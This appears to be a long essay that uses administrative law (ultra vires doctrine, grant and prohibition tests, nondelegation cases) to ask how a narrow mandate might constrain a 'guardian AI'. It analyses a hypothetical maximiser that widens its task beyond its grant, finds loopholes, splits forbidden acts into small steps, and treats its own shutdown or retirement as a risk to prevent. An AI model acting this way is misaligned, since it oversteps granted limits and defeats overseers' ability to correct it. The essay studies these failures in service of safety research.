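# Legal limits on agency power as a model for narrow AI mandates

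## What is a narrow mandate, and why look for one in administrative law?

A mandate is a task that one party, the principal, gives to another, along with powers to carry it out and limits on those powers. A narrow mandate covers only one stated task. Governments depend on such mandates. For instance, a legislature sets up an agency to approve medicines, gives it certain powers for that purpose, and relies on the courts to stop the agency if it goes further. Administrative law governs this arrangement.

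Some writers on artificial intelligence want something similar for a very capable future AI system. This "guardian AI" would have authority to prevent catastrophes and would leave all other matters to people. The main worry is mission creep, in which a body's activity grows beyond its original task. Whether the methods that keep agencies to their tasks could also constrain a guardian AI depends on how those methods work and how the AI chooses what to do.

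### Proposals for a guardian AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems into kinds, which *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, defines as follows. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may lie far in the future. Bostrom thought the line between genie and sovereign was a fine one, and a guardian AI shows why. "Prevent pandemics" is a single command, but the work of carrying it out never ends, so a genie given that command would never stop to wait for another, and a guardian AI is in practice a sovereign with a small job.

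The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described one in some detail. His nanny is somewhat more intelligent than people, has access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and keeps the planet under control while humanity works out what kind of advanced AI it wants. It must cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, but its list of goals is long. It must also help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing, and it must prevent the development of any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. That last goal is not limited to any subject and covers whatever gets in the nanny's way. Goertzel added safeguards, among them a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. He also wanted the nanny to be open-minded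 when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, though he conceded that it might misread this goal too.

A later proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, starts by giving an artificial superintelligence (ASI) a much smaller job, keeping world peace. Its name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. The system would chiefly prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, while national police would still handle ordinary murders. But the proposal adds other duties. The system must stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that is not aligned to it, resist attempts to shut it down outside agreed procedures, block premature claims to outer space, and prevent extortion in negotiations between countries. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* goes further and proposes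 putting such a system aboard every probe that leaves the solar system.

Each addition has a reason. A rival superintelligence would be the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to keep the peace. But this is still mission creep, and it happens on paper, before any machine exists. Human drafters extend the job as soon as they ask what might defeat it.

### An invented charter

The following charter is fictional. It is short enough to argue about, and each legal doctrine can be applied to the same wording.

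> The system shall prevent the release of engineered pathogens able to kill more than one million people. For this purpose it may inspect and block orders for synthetic DNA, and take such other measures as in its judgment are necessary.

Synthetic DNA is DNA that companies manufacture to a customer's specification, and somebody building a dangerous virus might order pieces of it. The charter thus names one power that closely fits the danger and then adds a general power with no list attached. Suppose the system does three things:

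- Act A: it blocks one suspicious DNA order.
- Act B: it makes every laboratory install its monitoring software.
- Act C: it shuts down an unrelated AI project that might make pathogens easier to design in ten years.

Act A uses the power the charter names. Acts B and C have no basis in the charter except its closing words, and act C also needs a ten-year forecast.

### Why a maximiser would widen its task

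An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the act with the highest probability-weighted value by its own goals. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, explained in a talk how such an agent goes beyond a small task. MIRI's transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, uses the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, whose job is to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water can never raise its score above 1. But the broom can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure and has resources to spare, it will fetch one more pail because doing so raises the probability a little.

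The charter works the same way. Suppose the system scores 1 if nobody releases a covered pathogen in the next twenty years and 0 if somebody does. If p is the probability of a release, the expected score is 1 − p, so the best act is the one that makes p smallest. To use invented numbers, suppose p starts at 1%, act A cuts it to 0.9%, act B then cuts it to 0.5%, and act C cuts it to 0.49%. The expected score rises from 0.990 to 0.991, then to 0.995, then to 0.9951. Each act improves on stopping, so the system performs all three and looks for a fourth. Some risk always remains, and the system keeps acting as long as any available measure would lower it. Nothing in the calculation marks where pathogen control ends and another subject begins.

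The system's goal never changes in this story. Goertzel answered critics who feared a power-hungry nanny by asking why a machine would swap its goals for selfish ones. He may well be right that it would not, but mission creep can happen without that change. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems in general will seek resources and power, and Goertzel replied that this applies only to systems that compete with rough equals. But the broom keeps fetching water even though it has no competitors.

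Designers could penalize the system for the harm its measures do, so that it stops once the harm from the next measure outweighed the risk it removed. But the stakes are so large that even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a drastic measure. Act C lowers p by one part in 10,000. Against a pathogen that kills a million people, that reduction saves 100 lives on average, so the system closes the AI project unless its designers have valued the project at more than 100 lives. They would also need to assign values to everything else people care about, and the limit on the system's power would still change with the system's own estimates of risk.

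If p would rise when the overseers switched the system off, the off switch is one more risk for the system to reduce. Soares drew this conclusion about the broom. At the time of the talk, he knew of no scoring rule that would make an agent indifferent to being switched off but still careful to keep the switch working.

The usual argument that a real system would reason like this appeals to "coherence theorems". In Elliott Thornley's summary, the argument is that an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than another available strategy. Sufficiently advanced agents will not do that, so they will act like maximisers. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects that no theorem supports the first premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*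 (2021) argues that advanced systems need not be coherent in this sense, but will face some pressure to become more so.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that for a large class of goals no agent can maximise exactly in a reasonable time, so agents must approximate. This does little to help the guardian's overseers, since Soares's broom only looks for acts with a relatively high score, and an approximate maximiser still prefers a lower p to a higher one. Training is also a concern, because reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores an agent's acts with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective, as *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out. The survey also says the field would welcome a theory that could predict from an agent's training what it will in effect maximise. Without one, the maximiser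 is a plausible bad case, and nobody can tell in advance how closely a given system will resemble it.

### Agents that check their authority first

Suppose instead that the system first checks which acts it is authorised to take, and compares results only among those. Call the set of authorised acts D. The system looks for the act in D that makes p smallest, even if an act outside D would lower p more. Unlike the maximiser, it cannot go straight from "this would reduce the risk" to "do it", because reducing the risk does not place an act in D.

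Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call such a set a delegation envelope. An act lies inside the envelope if it passes four tests, which concern the meaning of the task, the evidence, the method and the institution's permission. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone with authority or does nothing. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but must refer an international trip to a person. The more serious the act, the more certain the agent must be that it passes all four tests. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it separates the quality of an answer from the authority to act on it, which a maximiser treats as one thing. For example, a security agent can correctly identify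 a compromised computer and still have no authority to delete the data on it.

There is formal work on agents of this general shape. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a learning method that improves an agent's performance on its mission subject to a rule in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The philosopher Mitchell Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, models an agent that ranks acts by how well they respect its duties and uses value only to break ties. He argues that no one can redescribe this agent as an expected-value maximiser, because its choices violate an axiom that every such maximiser obeys. (The axiom holds that if you ought to do something whether or not some event occurs, you ought to do it.)

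So the mission-creep argument does not carry over unchanged, but the same problem can arise in other ways. Barrington expects his agent to be motivated to find loopholes, since it still wants the value that its duties prevent it from obtaining. Risk is also a problem, because a duty not to do something leaves open how large a chance of doing it is acceptable. He rounds small expected violations down to zero, and then needs a safeguard against an agent that splits one forbidden act into many tiny ones. Armesto and Kolb find a similar problem with sequences of actions, where a user may have permission to draft a payment and to approve one, while the institution forbids the same person to do both. A guardian could arrive at act B through a hundred modest software requests, each apparently within its powers.

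The largest gap is in what D contains. The charter allows "such other measures as in its judgment are necessary". If the system interprets "necessary" as "lowers the risk", then D contains every act that lowers the risk, and the authority check gives the same answer as the maximiser. The check therefore depends heavily on how the system interprets "necessary" and on whose interpretation counts.

Barrington's duties also forbid certain acts and leave the agent free to do anything else, whereas a mandate permits only certain acts. No sensible list of forbidden atrocities would include Act C, since closing one project kills nobody. Act C is objectionable because nobody gave the system the power to do it. Public law has long experience with bodies that have only the powers they are given.

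### Agencies, enabling statutes and judicial review

An agency is an expert body that a legislature creates to deal with a specialised problem. It may make rules, decide cases and investigate violations, often with substantial independence. Its enabling statute is the law that creates it or gives it its powers. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official act was lawful. One ground for striking an act down is that it was ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers".

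Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, sees the same two difficulties in agencies and advanced AI. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and this expertise is often why the legislature created it. Its aims can also drift from its public purpose because of capture by outside interests or internal pressures. The overseers of a guardian AI would be in the legislature's position, probably with a wider gap in knowledge. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, build on such parallels in a broader research programme that uses legal rules and methods of interpretation to guide AI systems.

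*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), summarizing the economic theory of delegation, notes that no instructions can fully specify every contingency in advance, so outcomes depend on who controls the cases they leave open. This is the argument for the charter's last clause. The next engineered pathogen may not come from mail-order DNA, and a system that could only block orders would be unable to respond. Legislatures give agencies broad powers for much the same reason. The paper also distinguishes formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Overseers who choose from measures the guardian has drawn up, based on evidence it has gathered, would have formal authority but perhaps little real authority.

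Caputo's examples are more modest than a guardian AI. They include systems that propose risk thresholds or divide up testing resources within a company, in some cases with a person who must approve the result. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law is a poor fit for AI governance in many places. He thinks AI may have one advantage, since researchers might learn to inspect a system's reasoning more closely than any court can inspect an official's. Changing the mandate looks harder for an AI than for an agency. A legislature can amend or repeal an enabling statute, and the economic theory of delegation likewise assumes that an organisation can revise the limits it sets. The night-watchman proposal would let the major powers amend or retire their guardian by consensus, but that works only if the guardian does not treat its own retirement as a risk to reduce.

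## How does a court decide that a body has exceeded its powers?

A court reads the document that granted the power, which for an agency is its enabling statute, to see whether it authorizes what the body did. English judges developed much of this method in nineteenth-century disputes about companies. The method failed in company law because lawyers learned to draft grants of power so broad that almost nothing fell outside them.

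### Company objects clauses

Under the Companies Act 1862, the founders of an English company had to register a memorandum that stated its objects, the kinds of business it was formed to do. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's objects were to make and sell railway carriages and to carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later pulled out, and Riche sued.

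In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a company formed to make railway carriages had no power to build a railway, so its contract to do so was void from the start. Riche relied on the words "general contractors" in the company's memorandum, the document that set out its powers. Those words alone would cover almost any work, but Lord Cairns read them together with "mechanical engineers" and confined them to contracts of that trade, since otherwise the memorandum would not have limited the company's business at all. The shareholders could not make the contract valid by approving it afterwards, even unanimously, because they could not give the company a power it did not legally have.

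Taken strictly, this rule would stop a company from doing anything its founders had not listed. In *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), the House of Lords softened the rule when it upheld one railway company's agreement to supply rolling stock to another. Lord Selborne held that a court should allow whatever it can fairly regard as incidental to the authorised business, unless the legislature has forbidden it. Lord Blackburn added that when an Act creates a corporation for a particular purpose, anything the Act does not expressly or impliedly authorise is prohibited.

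Lawyers responded with longer lists of objects. Some judges then treated the first item as the main object and the rest as aids to it, so lawyers added a sentence declaring each item independent. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a company founded to run rubber and tobacco estates had underwritten shares in an oil company. Its memorandum contained a very long list and such a sentence, and the Lords reluctantly held that the deal was within its powers. Lord Wrenbury complained that memoranda now buried a company's real object under a mass of words.

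*Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) went further. A housebuilder claimed a £20,000 fee for introducing another firm to a source of finance, and that firm replied that finding finance was outside the housebuilder's objects. But those objects included any other business that the directors thought the company could profitably carry on alongside its main one. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring the deal within the objects, so the limit on the directors now depended on what they believed.

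The Companies Act 2006 largely ended the ultra vires doctrine for companies. A company's objects are now unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, and even then a contract with an outsider is not invalid because the company lacked the power to make it. Directors who ignore a restriction may still be liable to the company. Part of the old rule still applies to charities. Few people had reason to defend the doctrine, because the founders who wrote the limits wanted freedom for their own company, and the loss from a void contract could fall on an outsider like Riche.

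The invented charter's general clause, which allows "such other measures as in its judgment are necessary", closely resembles the one in *Bell Houses*.

### Public bodies

The doctrine that a body cannot act beyond its powers survived for public bodies, which do not write their own grants of power. In the 1980s the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham entered into hundreds of interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum and one gains when rates move in its favour. The council argued that the swaps were lawful under a statute that let it do anything "conducive or incidental to" its functions, because borrowing was one of those functions and swaps helped it manage its debts.

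In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords held that all the council's swaps were unlawful. Parliament had set out in detail how councils could borrow, so they had no implied power to trade in swaps, and an act is not incidental to a function merely because it is convenient or profitable. The Court of Appeal would have upheld swaps made to reduce the risk on the council's real debts, but the Lords would not. The ruling left the banks on the other side with worthless contracts.

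The American counterpart is *American School of Magnetic Healing v McAnnulty* (1902). The school used the post to sell healing through the power of the mind, and the Postmaster General stopped its mail under statutes aimed at fraud. The Supreme Court held that the value of such healing was a matter of opinion and could not be proved fraudulent, so the statutes gave him no authority to stop the mail. Shah (2026), in *The Right Standard for Ultra Vires Claims*, stresses that the Court simply asked whether any statute authorised the act, and did not require the school to show an extreme error.

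Congress made review of agencies routine with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which tells courts to set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations". *Louisiana Public Service Commission v FCC* (1986) shows that such limits hold even when an agency has a good reason to exceed them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted state regulators to use its accounting method when they set local telephone rates, although Congress had denied it authority over those rates. The FCC argued that the states' methods would frustrate the national policy of competition. The Supreme Court answered that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some, and that an agency could override Congress if it were free to exceed a limit whenever doing so served its policy. Much like the maximiser, the FCC had argued that it could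 take a measure because the measure would help.

### A weaker test

In all of these cases the court asked whether someone had granted the power. This can be called the grant test. American courts also use a prohibition test, under which a challenger must show that the body broke a specific ban. That is much harder to show, so the prohibition test limits the body much less.

The prohibition test comes from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The National Labor Relations Board decides which employees will bargain together as one unit. At a Westinghouse plant, it put nine non-professional employees into a unit with 233 professionals. The statute barred mixed units unless a majority of the professionals voted for them, and the Board had refused to hold a vote. In court, the Board did not deny breaking this rule, but argued that no court could hear the complaint because the statute allowed review only of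 its final orders, and its decision about the unit was not a final order.

The Supreme Court let the professionals' union sue anyway, but only because the Board had both exceeded its delegated powers and violated a prohibition the Court called "clear and mandatory". In *Boire v. Greyhound* (1964) the Court refused to extend this exception to cases where an agency had merely reached a legally mistaken conclusion.

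The terms are narrow because Congress sometimes restricts who may challenge an agency, when, and over which orders. Those restrictions would have little effect if a challenger could avoid them all by alleging that the agency had exceeded its powers.

### Nuclear waste in Texas

The difference between the tests decided the ultra vires claims in the Supreme Court case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the possession of nuclear materials, gave a private company a 40-year licence to store spent reactor fuel in West Texas, hundreds of miles from the nearest reactor. Texas sued, along with Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region. They argued that federal law gave the Commission no power to license private storage away from a reactor. A federal appeals court agreed and cancelled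 the licence.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without deciding whether the Commission had the power. The Hobbs Act lets only a "party aggrieved" challenge such a licence, and the majority held that the only parties are the applicant and those the Commission admits to its proceeding. Texas had submitted comments but never asked to be admitted. Fasken had asked, but the Commission had refused, and a different court had rejected Fasken's challenge to that refusal.

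The remaining argument was that anyone may challenge an ultra vires act. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, applied *Leedom* and rejected this argument for two reasons. Texas and Fasken had presented an ordinary disagreement about a statute's reach as something more serious, and they could have got into court another way, by seeking admission and appealing if the Commission refused. He quoted a lower court's description of a *Leedom* claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

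Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought that commenting on the proposal was enough to make Texas and Fasken parties. He found the question of power easy, because a 1982 statute allowed interim storage at reactors and at federally owned sites, and this site was neither. He also objected that the Commission had used its own rules to decide who could challenge it, by shutting the objectors out of its hearing. No justice, including Gorsuch, defended the theory that anyone may challenge an ultra vires act.

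The licence survived because six justices ruled that the objectors were not entitled to challenge it. Those six did not decide whether the Commission had the power to issue it, though they said that history and precedent gave the Commission's view significant support. The other three thought the licence plainly unlawful. As a result, any limit on the Commission's power went unenforced in this case.

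### Which test applies to the executive?

Lawyers soon disagreed about the scope of this ruling. The President is not an "agency" under the APA, so people who challenge his own decisions often have no statute to sue under and rely on the courts' older power to stop unlawful official acts. Shah counts ultra vires claims in 118 of the 577 cases filed against the second Trump administration by 20 January 2026. If the prohibition test applied to all these claims, most would probably fail.

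One such case, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. By statute the President may remove a governor only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was firing Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud from before she joined the Board. A district court blocked the removal while her lawsuit proceeded, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift the order. The government argued, among other things, that Cook had to show a breach of a specific prohibition.

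Shah, whose employer, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of the District of Columbia, filed a brief in the case, argued that the government had mistaken an exception for the rule. In her view, the prohibition test applies only where Congress has restricted review and the challenger is trying to get around the restriction, and the grant test of *McAnnulty* applies in all other cases. Her best evidence is *Harmon v. Brucker*, from the same year as *Leedom*. Soldiers challenged the less-than-honourable discharges that the army had given them for conduct before they enlisted. No statute restricted review, and the Court asked only whether the law authorised the Secretary of the Army to issue such discharges.

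The government answered that Congress had restricted review, because the APA covers agencies but not the President. Shah replied that the APA preserves other remedies and that nothing in its history suggests Congress wanted to shield presidents. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* had made a similar argument soon after the Texas ruling. It noted that courts had for decades been strict with claims that an agency exceeded its statute and far more permissive with claims against presidents.

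The Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts held that a governor with a fixed term, removable only for cause, is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A social-media post that called on her to resign gave her neither. In a footnote, he added that people may sue to prevent an injurious act by a public officer even where Congress has not provided for the suit. The Court did not mention *Leedom* or choose between the tests.

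The ACLU of the District of Columbia, on its page *Trump v. Cook*, reads the decision as an application of the grant test. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that the majority had not accepted Cook's ultra vires claim, but had waived the requirements of the Texas case for her. On both readings the prohibition test did not stop her, and this is the safest conclusion to draw from the decision. The ACLU's reading goes a little beyond the opinion, which never states a standard for such claims. The ruling was also interim. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that whether the President had cause to remove Cook will depend on facts that the lower courts have yet to examine.

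The majority in *Cook* upheld the Federal Reserve's independence from the President because of a long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. In another footnote, it cautioned that it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. A guardian AI that its overseers could not easily dismiss would also need its independence tied to a specific subject, because protection from dismissal becomes more dangerous as the job grows.

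### What silence means

Under the grant test, an agency lacks any power that its statute does not give it. A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but an agency exists only because a statute created it. No legislature could list every power it withholds, so a law that creates a medicines regulator does not need to forbid it to run the railways.

The National Mediation Board could investigate disputes over who represented railway workers when the workers asked it to. It claimed that it could also do so without their request, since no provision said otherwise. In *Railway Labor Executives' Association v. National Mediation Board* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected this claim, reasoning that agencies would have virtually limitless authority if courts presumed a power wherever Congress had not withheld one.

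The rule also puts the burden of asking on the right party, because a body that wants a new power knows what it wants and can ask the legislature for it. If silence counted as a grant of power, the legislature would have to foresee each new use of power and forbid it in advance. The overseers of a guardian AI more capable than themselves would have almost no hope of doing that.

But judges can disagree about whether a statute is silent. In the Texas case, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 never mentioned spent fuel. Gorsuch thought Congress had not addressed its storage. The Supreme Court majority thought the Act's general power to license nuclear materials already covered spent fuel, as the Commission had assumed for about fifty years. They also disagreed about the 1982 statute, which said that "nothing" in it authorised private storage away from reactors. Gorsuch read this as an emphatic refusal,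 while Kavanaugh read it as a rule for interpreting only the 1982 statute that left any older power unchanged.

Kavanaugh also answered that if the 1954 Act did not cover spent fuel, it did not prohibit private companies from possessing the fuel either, so the company in Texas could have built its store without a licence. Likewise, if the charter gives the guardian no authority over some dangerous technology, people would be free to use that technology until somebody passes a law.

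Judges may read limits as well as powers into a statute that does not mention them. In *Cook*, the majority read notice and a hearing into the Federal Reserve Act, which mentions neither, because courts had long required them for offices of that kind. Thomas pointed to dozens of statutes in which Congress had explicitly required a hearing.

Serious arguments support the opposite presumption, that a public body may do anything not forbidden. Dangers change faster than statutes, and outsiders such as the banks in *Hazell* lose money when a court finds a limit they had not seen. Parliament eventually accepted arguments of this kind for English councils. The Localism Act 2011 lets a council do anything that individuals generally may do, unless a statute restricts it.

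This freedom does not cover compulsion, because individuals may trade, lend and give advice but may not compel their neighbours to do things. A council that wants to compel someone still needs a statute that lets it. All three of the guardian's acts are compulsion, even act A, which stops a company from filling an order it was free to fill. A presumption on the English model would therefore authorise none of them.

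*Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979) shows the danger of going further. An English judge held that the police could tap a suspect's telephone because no law forbade it. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights found that the tapping violated the suspect's right to privacy because English law did not define the power clearly enough, and Parliament passed a statute on tapping the following year. Bodies with new technical abilities are the most likely to find that nobody has forbidden what they want to do. Some AI agents already treat whatever nobody has forbidden as allowed.

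### Acts A, B and C

The table applies both tests to the charter, which contains no prohibitions.

| Act | Did the charter grant the power? | Did the act break a specific prohibition? |
|---|---|---|
| A: blocks one suspicious DNA order | Yes, by name | No |
| B: makes every laboratory install monitoring software | Only if the general clause covers it | No |
| C: shuts down an unrelated AI project | Only if the general clause covers it | No |

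Act A passes the grant test only if its purpose is to stop engineered pathogens able to kill more than a million people, because the charter grants the power to block orders "for this purpose". If the system blocked an order because somebody might use it to make a mild virus, it would exceed its powers, even though the charter lets it block orders.

For act B, a court could first ask whether the software is incidental to inspecting DNA orders. A program that reported each laboratory's orders might be, but one that watched everything in the laboratory would not be, at least on the reasoning in *Hazell*, where usefulness was not enough. If the software is not incidental, act B depends on the general clause. A judge who followed Lord Cairns would confine "such other measures" to measures like the one named beside it, so act B would probably fail. Under *Bell Houses*, the judge would ask only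 whether the system honestly thought the software necessary, and act B would pass.

Act C is further from the named power, so the first judge would reject it more easily, but the second would still allow it. Requiring honesty was useful for company directors, who might invent a business reason to cover a private interest. It would not stop a maximiser that closes the AI project to lower the risk slightly, because the maximiser is sincere.

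The prohibition test allows all three acts, whichever judge is right about the general clause. If the overseers added a ban on closing research projects, the system might cut off the project's electricity instead. To stop act C with prohibitions, someone would have to think of both the act and its substitutes in advance.

The charter's drafters would have good reasons to restrict who may challenge the guardian, since open access to the courts would let a would-be poisoner delay the blocking of an order. But in American law, a restriction of that kind moves a challenger from the grant test to the prohibition test. Drafters who restrict challenges for the sake of speed could therefore weaken every limit in the charter without changing the mandate's wording.

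## How must a mandate be written if it is to limit anyone?

The grant test compares an act with the words of the grant, so it limits little if those words cover everything. The founders of an English company were free to write such words. Congress has less freedom, at least in theory, because the Constitution gives it "all legislative Powers" and the Supreme Court has long held that it may not pass them on. Under this rule, the nondelegation doctrine, a court can reject the grant itself, even if the agency stayed within its words.

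### The intelligible principle

Congress cannot set every customs duty or railway rate itself, so judges need a line between giving away lawmaking power and asking for help in carrying out a law. Chief Justice Taft drew one in *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). An importer of barium dioxide had paid a duty of six cents a pound after the President raised it from the four cents set by Congress. The Tariff Act of 1922 let the President raise or lower a duty by up to half if he found that the change would offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. The Court upheld the duty because Congress had given the President "an intelligible principle" to follow.

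In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the latest major Supreme Court case on this question, Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Courts and the public can then tell whether the agency has obeyed.

The Supreme Court has struck down only two of Congress's delegations of power for lack of guidance, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Both rulings came in 1935 and concerned President Roosevelt's programme for industrial recovery. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban the shipment of oil produced above state quotas, without any guidance on whether or when to do it. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, a jury had convicted a family of Brooklyn poultry dealers of breaking a "code of fair competition". Trade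 groups could write such codes for almost any industry, and the President could make them law with little guidance beyond the goal of economic recovery.

*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) comes closest to the guardian AI's situation. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". Ozone has no known safe level, so any limit above zero leaves some risk. A lower court objected that the EPA could choose any figure between zero and the level of London's killer fogs, and asked the agency to supply a principle of its own. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It held that "requisite" meant neither more nor less strict than necessary, and that Congress did not have to specify how much of a harm is too much. It also said that if the statute had lacked a principle, the agency could not have fixed the problem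 by promising to use only part of its power.

The second point counts against a guardian whose only limits are its own promises of restraint. The first shows how little the test demands, because a statute can pass without specifying how much risk is acceptable, which is the instruction a maximiser most needs. No EPA administrator has set the ozone limit at zero, which would close much of modern industry, but a maximiser scored only on lung disease would set it there under the same statute.

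In *Whitman*, the Court also held that Congress must give more guidance when it grants wider power. Congress needs to give an agency little if any guidance on how to define "country elevators", a type of grain store, but must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy. The Court has not struck down a statute for lack of guidance since *Schechter*, no matter how much power the statute gave.

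The Supreme Court nearly revived the doctrine in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of a sex-offender registration law to people convicted before it passed, which sounds like permission to include all, some or none of them. Four justices upheld the law by reading it to require him to register them all as soon as was feasible. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold it but said he would support rethinking the test. The other three justices who took part would have struck it down.

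### The telephone subsidy

The *Consumers' Research* case tested how much that dissatisfaction mattered. Since 1996, telephone carriers have had to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue to get the percentage of revenue each carrier must pay. At 25%, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million and may pass the cost on to its customers. Congress set no rate or maximum and required only that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programme.

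Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, objected to the rate of 25.2% for early 2022 and asked for 0%. It argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress must put a number on any tax, such as a fixed rate or a cap. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It had twice rejected a special rule for taxes, and Congress had let other bodies, including the Federal Reserve, raise money without setting a number itself. Kagan added that a number need not limit anyone, since a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test while one with tight limits in words would fail it.

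Kagan then looked for limits in the words of the statute. She held that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrive, he has not followed your instructions. But the maximum depends on the programme being funded, and the FCC could still choose an extravagant one and collect enough to pay for it. So Kagan turned to what the money was for. Congress had named the recipients, and had limited the subsidies to services that most households already buy, that are affordable, and that are essential to education, health or safety. The FCC could add its own principles only if they were consistent with those limits.

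Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that Kagan had rewritten the statute. Congress had only required the FCC to "consider" most of these criteria, and the FCC itself had held for years that each "must be considered, but not each necessarily met". He thought that even Kagan's reading would let the FCC buy every American a mobile phone, since most people have one. He also pointed out that the rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, partly because carriers' revenue from calls had shrunk.

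Gorsuch is probably right about "consider", which in ordinary English does not mean "satisfy". The spending figures are weaker evidence. He found that spending had nearly doubled since 1998, after adjusting for inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that charges had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion. Neither comparison shows whether the words limit the FCC, because an agency can spend more on the same purpose or take up a new one without spending more.

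Two provisions let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. Kagan, writing for the majority, declined to decide whether they were valid, because nobody had challenged them separately. Gorsuch took this as a sign that even the majority could not defend them.

### What the test excludes

After this decision, Congress may not hand a subject to an agency without any policy or criterion, as it did in 1935. It may give an agency power to act in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates if the rest of the statute gives those words some content. It need not set a number or state how much risk is acceptable. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, concluded that the Court's interest in a stricter test "seems to be losing steam", probably because the justices have found other ways to restrain agencies. They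 no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, and they require clear authorisation for very large powers.

The invented charter would probably satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Its policy is clear, the danger is specific, and a judge could read "necessary" as Scalia read "requisite", to mean enough but no more than enough. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, noted in his concurrence that the doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security, and a court might well count guarding against engineered plagues as national security.

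But the ceiling would do little to limit the guardian, even though the charter is intelligible enough for a court. "Sufficient" can limit a subsidy fund because the fund's bills add up to a definite sum, and once the carriers have paid that sum, the FCC has no reason under the statute to collect more. The risk of a pandemic never falls to zero, so a maximiser will always have some further measure that is "necessary" to reduce it.

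### Ways to write a limit

Legislators have other devices, which they use whether or not the Constitution requires them.

The most direct way to limit an agency is to list its powers. The Federal Reserve Act lists the assets that the Reserve Banks may buy, such as gold and federal debt, and corporate bonds are not among them. This limit proved incomplete, because in 2020 the Federal Reserve used a separate emergency power to lend to a company set up for the purpose, and the company bought corporate bonds.

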